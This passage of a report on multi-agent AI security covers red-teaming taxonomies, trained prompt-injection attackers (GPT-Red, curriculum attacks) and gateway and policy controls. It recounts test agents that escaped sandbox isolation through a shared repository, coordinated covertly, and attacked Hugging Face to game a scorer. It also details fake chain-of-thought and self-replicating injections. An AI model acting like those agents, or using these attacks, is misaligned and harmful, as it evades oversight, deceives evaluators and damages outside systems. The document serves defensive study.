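The lack of a control group matters most for the apparent defences. After the manifesto appeared, agents refused attacks that had previously succeeded. The manifesto may have caused the refusals, but so may the agents' memories of earlier attacks or a change in the testers' wording. To separate these explanations, the testers could save a copy of the network before the manifesto, attack both versions in the same way and compare the results. Microsoft Research calls for controlled benchmarks to measure risks and defences.

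### Seven additions to Microsoft's taxonomy

Companies that red-team many systems can look for patterns across them. In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team published a list of ways agent systems can fail, based largely on interviews and forecasts. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, published by Microsoft in June 2026, added seven categories to the list after 12 months of attacks on deployed systems. The right-hand column of the table applies each new category to the accounts assistant.

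| Failure mode | What happens | Example in the accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third-party component carries plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour | A downloaded prompt template favours one supplier |
| Goal hijacking | Text that seems to belong to the task redirects the agent's aim | The aim shifts from checking an invoice to getting it paid |
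| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the orchestrator accepts the claim | The web reader claims to speak for the finance department |
| Computer-use agent visual attack | Hidden text or images direct an agent that works through a graphical interface | A supplier's page contains instructions too small for people to read |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later steps | A harmless-looking letter mentions a "new bank" an hour before the invoice arrives |
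| MCP and plugin abuse | A tool server misuses the protocol, for instance by overriding a trusted server | A calendar tool's description changes how the model uses the bank tool |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or memory layout | The assistant tells an outsider where it stores account numbers |

The categories overlap. A poisoned tool description could count as a supply chain compromise or as MCP abuse, so two teams might classify the same attack differently.

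Microsoft found that attacks often combined several weaknesses. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on system details that the testers had first extracted, often just by asking. Text planted in outside content was the most reliable entry point, and one successful injection could leave instructions in an agent's memory for later sessions. The testers bypassed human approval more consistently than any other safeguard.

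For this reason, the Red Team advises testing multi-step chains across complete tasks. For example, a tester might ask the accounts assistant where it keeps account numbers, send a document that makes it save a false number to memory, and submit an invoice a week later. Following the whole task would reveal the payment to the false account, which a tester could miss by grading each reply separately.

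The Red Team does not name the systems it tested or say how many there were, and it describes results as "high frequency" without giving counts. It also chose which patterns to publish. The taxonomy is therefore useful as a list of things to try, but a company can't use it to work out which failure is most likely in its own system.

### Isolation that failed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of individual models when the agents formed an unplanned network. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Two staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and transcripts.

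OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. The agents ran in separate sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and were not intended to communicate. However, the sandboxes installed software from the same internal package repository, Artifactory. The permissions needed to install packages also let an agent create folders there, and other agents could read the folder names. One agent with an impossible task used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

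Many agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They had already worked out the hidden codes but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the codes. They turned to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, for more information about the scorer. After one agent found login credentials for the platform on the internet, about 700 joined an attack on it. They ran commands on the company's servers and, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), obtained some private data. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

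One agent in effect became the network's orchestrator, though no control plane had authorised it. It sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Messages from other agents could also lead an agent to act despite its doubts. OpenAI describes one that paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused, but METR found that over 90% of the 533 established users of the board soon joined in.

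OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes and assumed this would isolate them, but isolation also depended on every service the sandboxes shared. Since May, agents had been leaving each other notes in a shared repository, using a login that OpenAI had given to all of them. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to this message board, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. After heavy agent traffic crashed the repository on 4 July, OpenAI withdrew the shared login, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board, because they could still write something that others could read.

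A more direct test would place a random marker in one sandbox and try to recover it from another through each shared service, including its file names, caches and error messages. This test can miss channels that testers overlook, so someone also has to monitor shared services for unexpected writes while the agents run. Leaks between sandboxes can also distort the evaluation, because agents that share answers no longer provide separate measurements of what one agent can do.

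OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs only after new alerts on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. It was not running its monitors for models' written reasoning on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made that estimate after it knew what to look for. Under its new stopping rule, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Had such a rule applied on 27 June, the burden of proof would have been on those who wanted to continue. OpenAI has also clarified who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

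OpenAI, which owned the system, set limits even on this outside investigation. It chose the dates and agreed the seven questions with the investigators. It could also remove non-public information, although METR states that any important removals were mentioned. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and whether the agents had used the board to attack other targets. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

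## Trained attackers and curricula of increasing difficulty

People devised most of the attacks in the exercises on live networks by hand, which limited how often they could repeat them. A language model can write thousands of attacks, and developers can train it to write better ones. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used language models to generate inputs that drew harmful text from other language models. The attacker models of 2026 target agents that have tools and learn from which of their attempts worked.

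### How a model learns to attack

Developers train these attackers by reinforcement learning. The model tries something, a program scores the result, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For the accounts assistant from the invoice example, one round could go like this:

1. The trainers choose a scenario. It consists of the employee's request to pay an invoice, the place in the invoice where the attacker may write, and a goal, such as a payment to a particular account.
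2. The attacker model writes several versions of the planted text, and the assistant processes each one in a separate run.
3. A program checks each run. The reward is 1 if the money went to that account and 0 if it did not.
4. The training adjusts the attacker model so that it writes more texts like the ones that earned a 1.

The attacker can be trained without access to the target's internals. *PISmith* (2026), for example, only requires that the attacker can send text to the target and see the response. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) adds a second reward for runs in which the target also completes the user's task. An agent that leaks a file but still books the user's flight attracts less attention than one that abandons the booking. To give that reward, the trainers must know whether the user's task succeeded. A developer testing its own product knows this, but an outside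 attacker usually has to build a copy of the system to find out.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models and keeps for internal use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained the model from GPT-5.5, with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models.

Each training round starts with a task, a defender model and a place where GPT-Red may insert text, such as the body of an email or one search result. GPT-Red is typically given the user's latest message and the original text at that spot. It writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. Only the final version is scored, and GPT-Red gets no reward if that version breaks the rules on what a realistic attacker could change. Otherwise, GPT-Red is rewarded if the defender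 carries out the attacker's goal. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it can't earn the full reward by refusing everything. Training then updates both models, a method called self-play.

Wallace and colleagues first tried self-play with a single defender, and the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. With many defenders, the attacker had to work out each one's weaknesses. They checked this in an early run with nine fixed defenders, where some attacks that worked on one defender failed on the others.

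The attacks also became more elaborate. Early in training, the attacker wrote simple commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it produced "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the planted text imitates the defender's reasoning. In one example, a doctored search result contained what looked like the defender's notes on an invented policy, followed by a command that would send private data to an outside server. The defender mistook the notes for its own earlier thinking and ran the command. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), attacks of this type succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1.

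OpenAI compared how well GPT-Red and human testers could attack GPT-5.1, using scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection challenge that were not part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. Not all of that gap comes from the training, because GPT-Red could try out its attacks on the target before submitting one. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without that access and much better with it. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. The comparison couldn't show this because it fixed the scenarios in advance.

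A second test better isolates the effect of the training because both models had the same tools. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten tasks. They could choose which task to attack next and use what they learned from one task on another. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept making progress.

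GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and takes requests over Slack. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red had added false metadata that made its message appear to come from an administrator. A gateway that looked up the sender's account, instead of relying on the text of the message, would probably have stopped this version of the attack.

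### Injections that copy themselves

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its attacker had found prompt injections that make an agent reproduce them. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the discovery to 27 June. According to a trade report, CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI had given the attacker its usual goals and the additional goal of making the target repeat the injection in a public output channel.

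In the simplest example, a user asked an agent to answer an email and book a training session for Thursday at 5pm. A hidden passage in the email told the agent to reply only in Spanish and to quote the whole email at the end, supposedly so that a scheduling system could index it. The agent did both, so its reply carried the passage to the next reader. A filter for dangerous requests would be unlikely to flag an instruction about language and quoting. In a more damaging example, a fake system warning in a dataset led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file.

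The email and file attacks came from a GPT-Red-style attacker built on GPT-5.4-mini, and the target used the same small model. In a third case, GPT-5.5 attacked GPT-5.5 by leading an agent through a series of Slack messages. All three cases were simulated. Cross also points out that OpenAI's examples show one agent copying the text, not a chain of agents infecting one another.

OpenAI published the finding because it considered this type of injection new, but in 2024 Prompt Infection had already demonstrated injections that spread between agents. OpenAI's new result is that a training process found such texts by itself once they earned a reward. OpenAI now includes self-copying among the attacker's goals when it trains new models.

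### When every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning only works if some attempts succeed. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to attack OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. When they trained it directly against either model, it had no working attack at the start or end of training.

The reason is that *PISmith*, the method Yin and colleagues used, scores each attempt against a group of attempts at the same task. The score is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and it determines how strongly the training encourages or discourages that attempt. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, the average is 0.125, so the success scores about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every score is 0.

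Yin and colleagues call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. If a single attempt at a task succeeds with probability *s*, then all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *s*)^*K* and all succeed with probability *s*^*K*. The chance of an informative group is what remains:

1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*

For *K* = 8, this is about 0.8% when *s* is 0.001 and 83% when *s* is 0.2. It falls to 34% when *s* is 0.95, so a target can also be too easy to learn from. Yin and colleagues average this quantity over all the training tasks, since *s* differs from task to task.

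*PISmith* deals with rare successes by giving them extra weight and by rewarding the attacker for varying its texts. Neither solves the problem when there are no successes, because there is nothing to weight and the reward for variety doesn't indicate which texts are better.

### Choosing the next target

Yin and colleagues' solution is a curriculum that keeps the tasks the same and changes the target model. The attacker first trains against a model it can already beat occasionally, then moves to a more robust one. They used AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 attack cases across GitHub, shopping and daily life. They trained the attacker only on the 180 GitHub cases and tested it on all 560, with ten attempts at each. In the table, the single-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The other rate is the share of cases in which at least one of the ten attempts succeeded.

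| Target in the test | Models the attacker trained against, in order | Single attempt | Within ten attempts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Luna only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5-nano, Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Terra only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5-nano, Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
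| GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Ordering a curriculum from weak to strong targets is not enough. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-5-nano as the first target, success against Luna within ten attempts fell from 87.5% to 1.4%. Skipping Luna on the way to Terra had a similar effect. The 45.0% success rate against Terra includes the GitHub cases that the attacker had trained on. In the two areas it had not seen, the rates were 45.0% for daily life and 31.7% for shopping.

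One example suggests why GPT-4o-mini was a poor first target. A user asks an agent to invite a colleague to a code repository, and the attacker wants the agent to post a compliment in a different repository. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini wrote an order in capital letters cancelling the user's request, but more robust models resist text that openly contradicts the user. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano kept the user's request and presented the compliment as a step that had to come first. It also made threats, but dropped most of them after the Luna stage. After the Terra stage, it just rewrote the request as four numbered steps, with its own step first. Unlike training on GPT-4o-mini, training on GPT-5-nano had given the attacker an approach it could refine in later stages.

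To avoid wasting a training run, Yin and colleagues test each stage before starting it. They stop updating the attacker, run it against the candidate targets and choose the most robust one it can beat at least occasionally. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. Adding the Luna stage raised its success rate to 1.9%, which was too low for a useful attack but high enough for further training.

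Those successes came from only 11 of the 180 tasks (6.1%). If every task had the same 1.9% success rate, about 14% of groups of eight would have been informative. The true share must have been lower, because most tasks produced no successes. The attacker could still learn from the few that did and apply what it learned elsewhere.

An attacker that scores zero may still have a small chance of success. With a true success rate of 1 in 600, it would fail 1,800 times in a row about 5% of the time. The attacker that skipped Luna eventually had a few successes against Terra, so starting with no successes severely hinders training but doesn't always prevent it. Yin and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so small differences in the table are hard to interpret. The collapses are much larger, and the test before the Terra stage helps explain one of them.

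The trained attacker also worked on models it had never trained against. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 47.3% of cases on GPT-6-Luna, 21.8% on Gemini-3.6-flash and 95.4% on DeepSeek-v4-flash. The benchmark's standard fixed attack never succeeded on any of them. A company can therefore face a strong attacker even if outsiders have no access to the model the company uses.

### Why ten attempts added so little

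At least one of ten attempts against Terra succeeded in 45.0% of cases. If every attempt had an independent 18.3% chance of success, that figure would be about 87% (1 − 0.817^10). The successes were therefore concentrated in fewer cases, where about four in ten attempts succeeded on average.

This could mean that some cases are hard for any attacker, for instance because the planted text may appear too late in the task to change anything. It could also mean that the attacker has one basic approach, so ten versions of it succeed or fail together. The published rates can't separate the two explanations, but a tester could do so by giving the unbroken cases to an attacker with a different approach. If the new attacker broke many of them, those cases were vulnerable to attacks the first one didn't try.

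The concentration also affects how a company should read a test report. A single-attempt rate doesn't predict what a persistent attacker will achieve, so the report should also give the rate over repeated attempts. Further attempts at the same cases with the same attacker will probably find fewer new failures than the single-attempt rate suggests. But a real attacker can choose which cases to target. Someone who discovers that the accounts assistant mishandles one type of invoice will keep sending that type, and the average over all types will then understate the danger.

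### Training the defenders

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its other models more robust by including successful attacks in their training, a method called adversarial training. It had already used a trained attacker on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, as it reported in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). That attacker tried its injections in a simulator that, according to CyberScoop, showed how the target agent would behave if it encountered them. According to a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI then trained updated agents against the attacker and prioritized the attacks that still worked.

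OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in its family, on attacks from GPT-Red. It reports that Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, that fake chain-of-thought attacks now work less than 10% of the time, and that the model lost no ordinary capability. The doctored invoice, however, is an indirect injection. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's indirect injections succeed against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time on the challenge scenarios.

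A defender may learn to recognise one attacker's habits but remain vulnerable to others. To check for such overfitting, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets, and all of agentic coding, out of its training. On this withheld material, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in every set and 89% in the best one, so its robustness carried over to new material, though far from completely. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the 2025 challenge, but those attacks predate the model.

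Yin and colleagues' attacker is a more independent check because it played no part in OpenAI's training. After the Terra stage, with no practice on Sol, it broke Sol in 7.3% of cases within ten attempts. That is a good result for Sol, but the attacker would probably do better if trained against Sol, which Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to do. Further training against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2 raised the same attacker's success rate on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. The improved attacker also succeeded in 73.9% of cases against the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, which Meta had presented as more resistant to prompt injection.

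Weak tests can make a defence look stronger than it is. On a Qwen model trained with SecOPD, a method meant to protect models from attackers who adapt, the fixed attack succeeded in 3.6% of attempts and the untrained attacker in none. The trained attacker, which had never practised on that model, succeeded in 49.0% of attempts and in 87.1% of cases within ten attempts. A company that trains its agents against one attacker should therefore test them with a different one.

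A company should also test each model it uses, because the gap between Sol and Terra shows that robustness can differ widely within one family. Terra is considerably cheaper to query, and a company might well put the cheaper model in the agents that read outside text. Naik and colleagues found that a strong model helps most in those agents.

### From one agent to a team

GPT-Red and the attacker from Yin et al. both train against one agent at a time. GPT-Red may change a single tool response or a few unimportant files. Yin et al. vary the target model but not the arrangement of agents around it. He et al. and Arif et al. attacked teams of agents, but they didn't train a model to do it. A curriculum for orchestrated systems is therefore an extrapolation from the single-agent results.

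A curriculum may help because each handover between agents makes successful attacks rarer, leaving the attacker with fewer successes to learn from. Suppose, as an invented example, that a planted instruction has a 30% chance of surviving each handover, independently of the others. It would then survive three handovers 2.7% of the time. Real handovers are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows how quickly the learning signal could disappear.

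| Handovers | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that a group of eight is informative |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30% | 94% |
| 2 | 9% | 53% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 6% |

For the accounts assistant, the trainers could start by giving the invoice directly to the payments agent. Next they could put the file reader in between, then add the orchestrator and the web reader. In later stages they could change the topology, for example by having a second agent read the invoice independently. In the last stages they would switch on the defences.

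But the number of handovers is only a rough guide to difficulty. In Malla and Siby's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked the login data far more often as a team than as a single agent, so the team would have been the easier stage. Ordering the stages by measured difficulty, as Yin and colleagues do, would be safer, and changing one feature at a time would help the trainers tell why an attacker has stalled. GPT-Red's experience with a single defender also suggests mixing several topologies within a stage, because the attacker may otherwise learn only a quirk of one framework, such as the unfinished delegations that crashed Crew AI.

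The attacker's reward should depend on a verified effect. In the invoice example, a program would check whether money had arrived in a test account that stands in for the attacker's. If the reward depended on the orchestrator reading "payment complete", the attacker could earn it by planting a false status report. Partial rewards, for instance for getting the false account number into the file reader's summary, would provide a signal sooner, but they might produce an attacker that is good at getting its text copied but rarely obtains the payment. Partial progress is safer as a diagnostic, because it shows at which handover the attack fails.

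When a defence sits outside the model, such as a policy that allows payments only to the account on file, the attacker's reward may stay at zero however long it trains. The trainers then can't tell whether the control is sound or the attacker is too weak to find a way around it.

An intermediate stage could use a deliberately weakened policy, such as one that allows payments below £100 to changed accounts. A capable attacker should discover that it can split the £4,200 into 43 smaller payments. If it does so and still fails against the full policy, the failure is better evidence that the control works. The attacker might also find the way around the policy through the supplier file.

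The defenders would also need to train against a wider range of attacks. GPT-Red's injections arrive in outside content such as emails and web pages, but the payments agent receives its instructions from other agents. Attacks through that route worked at least once on every model Lupinacci and colleagues tested. Adversarial training for a team should therefore include poisoned messages from other agents, with the same reward for completing legitimate work. Without that reward, the payments agent could learn to reject the orchestrator's instructions and stop paying invoices.

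### Exercises for human testers

A company could use similar stages to train its own testers. The testers might first try to get a planted secret out of a single agent by asking for it, then hide an instruction in a document, then get a hidden instruction passed from one agent to another, and finally attack the complete system, including its gateway. None of the experiments on trained attackers measured how people learn, so this order would also be a guess to check in practice.

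Human testers may depend less on early successes than a model does. A tester can learn from a failed attack what to change next, for example by seeing in the logs that the file reader left the false account number out of its summary. GPT-Red can use such details while it revises an attack, but if all the final versions fail, the reward doesn't reflect which one came closest. Human testers can also question the scenario. Someone might notice, for example, that the assistant accepts new supplier details by email without an invoice, and the trainers could then add that route to the attacker model's practice scenarios.

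## Gateways and policies that check every agent action

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool but does not stop every attack, so a company also needs controls that work after an attacker has fooled the model.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of testing by the chipmaker's AI Red Team, on agents ranging from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. The agents that the team could exploit mostly shared four failures:

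- Nobody had restricted who could use the agent. Some agents held one person's credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network.
- The agent had tools that could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited outgoing network connections, so an attacker could send data out or control the machine remotely.
- Passwords and access keys lay in plain text where the agent could read them.

Developers had most often tried to prevent harm with a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky actions, and sometimes added a second model as a judge. The testers regularly got past both. When they claimed to be administrators who were debugging, one agent wrote and ran a program that gave them remote control. They also coaxed secrets out of agents in many small steps, or asked agents to install a malicious software package, a request that looks routine even though installation can run any code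 in the package.

NVIDIA concludes that the main controls have to sit outside the model, because an LLM judge is unreliable in the same way as the model it judges. The team gives no counts and mostly tested chat assistants, so its findings are more useful for deciding what to check than for estimating how often multi-agent systems fail.

### Sandboxes and network limits

NVIDIA recommends running code only in a sandbox and blocking all outgoing connections except those on a short list. In the accounts assistant, the coder's sandbox would contain the invoice and the order but could not connect to the bank or the web. The coder should also be unable to write to settings files, because another program may later execute their contents.

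With such network limits in place, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. The agents still revealed secrets in their chat replies, so NVIDIA advises keeping long-lived credentials out of the sandbox.

NVIDIA would also allow package installation only from approved repositories. Agents should have read-only access to these repositories, since with write access they could use them to leave each other messages, as OpenAI's agents did.

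### One payment through the control plane

A sandbox can keep the coding agent away from the bank, but the payments agent needs access to the bank to do its job. The control plane must therefore check each payment, which requires seven parts. The agent registry lists the agents, their owners and their tools, and the policy store contains the rules. The gateway holds each call while the decision point checks it against the rules. An approval step sends doubtful calls to a person, the audit log records what happens, and the off switch shuts an agent down.

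Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a design for such a system. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built and tested one. Suppose a genuine invoice arrives and the payments agent asks to pay £4,200. A control plane that combined the two designs would handle the request like this:

1. The gateway receives the request and holds it. The request contains the agent's identity, the tool, the supplier, the amount and the account number.
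2. The gateway looks up the agent in the registry. Kaptein and colleagues store a hash there, which is a short fingerprint of the agent's definition, and compare it with the running agent at the start of each task.
3. The decision point fetches the current policy and the facts it needs, such as the account on file. LeanGuard takes these facts from the company's own systems, so a line in an invoice claiming that a manager has approved the payment has no effect.
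4. The decision point allows the payment, refuses it or asks for approval. LeanGuard refuses if a fact it needs is missing, which engineers call failing closed.
5. If the policy requires approval, a person sees the supplier, the amount and the account. In LeanGuard, an approval covers only that exact request and works once.
6. The gateway records the payment as started and only then sends it to the bank. If the bank's reply gets lost, the agent can't pay again while the outcome is unknown.
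7. The audit log stores the agent, its steps so far, the request, the relevant state of the company, the decision and the version of the policy. An auditor can then repeat the decision.

The off switch can use the same gateway. Once someone suspends the payments agent in the registry, the gateway blocks its calls. Suspending the agent doesn't recall a payment the bank has already made or stop a script still running in the coder's sandbox, so the company also needs a way to shut down the sandbox.

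### Why rules on single actions fall short

The AWS documentation page *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule that lets a user called John process refunds of less than $500. If the gateway checks each call separately, the rule also lets John process twenty refunds of $499 to the same customer.

The order of actions matters too. Reading a customer database and emailing someone outside the company are both routine, but an agent that reads the database and then sends the email may be leaking the data. The OMNI-LEAK attack combined permitted steps in this way. A company could avoid giving any agent both tools, but its agents could then do less useful work. In a team of agents, one could still read the data and another could send it.

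Kaptein and colleagues therefore propose "policies on paths". They define a policy as a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

*A* is the agent's identity, and *P* is the path of steps it has taken so far in the task. *s\** is the action it proposes, and Σ is the organisation's shared state, such as which agents have read which kinds of data. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs must give the same result so that an auditor can reproduce a decision. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

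The shared state lets a policy cover a team of agents. In one example, a bank must keep its advisers apart from its traders. An adviser's agent reads about a pending deal and then hands a task to a trader's agent. Each agent acts within its own permissions, but the shared state records that the adviser's agent has read the deal data, so the policy can block the handover.

When several policies apply, the engine combines their scores as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)… and then passes the action, blocks it, or steers it by pausing the task to give the agent a hint or ask a person. The combined score is the chance of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores could block an action that no single policy would.

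The proposal includes no experiments. Kyvvu, where Kaptein and Khan work, is developing a product in which the scores are severity ratings rather than measured probabilities. This may matter little in practice, because Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to be yes-or-no rules.

Some rules don't belong in a gateway. To decide which ones do, Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, suggest asking whether the software can see the event before it happens, whether the rule is clear enough to automate, and whether there is still time to intervene. "Pay only the account on file" passes all three tests, but "Don't overpay for paper" isn't clear enough to automate, so a person has to judge it.

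### A path policy for the invoice

A yes-or-no policy for the payments tool could set a condition on each of the four inputs and allow a payment only if all four conditions hold. The table applies this policy to two payments. In the first, the invoice is genuine. In the second, a doctored invoice three days earlier led the coder to save the attacker's account number in the supplier file as the supplier's own.

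| Input | Condition | Genuine invoice | False account on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The request comes from the registered payments agent | Met | Met |
| Path so far | The gateway has recorded that an agent fetched the order during this task | Met | Met |
| Proposed action | The account is the one on file, and the amount is no more than the company still owes on the order | Met | Met |
| State of the organisation | A person has confirmed any change to the account in the past 30 days, and no other task has paid this order | Met: the account has not changed in two years | Not met: the coder changed it three days ago and nobody confirmed it |
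| Decision | All conditions must hold | Pay | Refuse and alert a person |

A rule that only compared the payment with the supplier file would have allowed both. The check on the proposed action blocks the original fraud, because the new account number isn't on file. The condition on the path stops a payments agent that tries to pay before anyone has fetched the order.

The policy works only if changes to the supplier file also go through the gateway, because otherwise the shared state won't contain them. It also depends on the person who confirms a new account calling the supplier on a number the company already had, because the attacker may be reading the supplier's email.

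If two tasks check the same order at the same time, both may find it unpaid, so the gateway has to reserve the order for one of them before it decides on the other. Kyvvu's engine updates its shared state with a delay, and Kaptein and colleagues say it may miss violations when many agents act at once.

### Two tests of path rules

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on five Qwen models acting as customer service agents. Its rules can require that something happened earlier, happened in the previous step or has remained true since a given event. The agents made at least 33 calls that broke the rules and changed data when the guard was off, and none when it was on. The zero is nearly guaranteed by design, because the guard refuses whatever the rules forbid. The more informative result is the task completion rate, which was 72.7% without the guard and 70.9% with it when it explained its refusals,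 a difference that was not statistically significant.

In a second test, the success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% without the guard to 5.9% with it, and that of indirect ones fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Sankar and colleagues had let the agents read records but not change them, so tasks that needed a change could not succeed. In telecom, where the legitimate tasks needed no changes, the success rate stayed the same. Much of the protection may therefore have come from withholding write access, which a company could do without any path rules.

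Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a Google system that writes a new policy for each task. A language model produces the policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent reads any outside text. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first list the invoices, and may then pay only Acme and only an amount that appears in the list.

To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker fully controls the agent and checked whether any permitted sequence of calls would reach the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a set of short everyday tasks, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on which model wrote the policies. A list of permitted tools ruled out 83% to 87%. The gap was wider on Toolathlon, where the tasks are longer and the attacks misuse tools that the task needs. There, Sapien's policies ruled out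 64.6% of 212 attacks, and the tool list ruled out 32.4%.

These results are useful because they hold regardless of how well the agent resists injection. They assume that nobody can bypass Sapien and that the tools work as described.

### What a proof can cover

Sankar and colleagues used a proof checker to show that LeanGuard's decisions always match the meaning of the written policy. This guarantee holds only if LeanGuard receives correct facts and every important call passes through it.

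A broader guarantee would also cover the language model. Cryptographers define security as a game between an attacker and a system, and the same approach works for agents. The definition lists what the attacker can do, such as tamper with the training data or plant text in the model's input. The attacker wins if the system produces a result that breaks a stated requirement. A second game, without an attacker, tests whether the system does useful work, since an agent that refuses everything could otherwise count as secure.

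In this theory, access control splits the agent into a creative model that proposes actions and a deliberately uncreative one that only accepts or rejects them. If the first reliably proposes helpful actions and the second reliably recognises harmful ones, even under attack, together they meet both requirements.

The second model, the checker, is hard to build. Nobody can write a program that decides in general whether an action is helpful or harmless, and a malicious creative model might hide a message that the checker can't detect. The creative model therefore has to produce code that the checker can analyse. The invoice policy avoids much of this difficulty by checking only where the money goes.

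### Two commercial control planes

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a product built around a gateway between agents and their tools. The gateway blocks every call by default. A company can write rules in a language called Cedar or describe them in plain English for a language model to translate. A rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. The gateway hides tools that the policy would always refuse, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*.

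At first, the product judged each request separately. It now also offers temporal policies, which judge a call by what the agent has already done in the session, according to AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. The company decides where a session begins and ends. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* notes that a new session starts with an empty history. An attacker who can open one may therefore escape a rule that depends on earlier steps. Each session also handles only one authorisation request at a time, so agents that work in parallel would have to wait for each other or use separate sessions. If they used separate sessions, no single session would contain the whole path.

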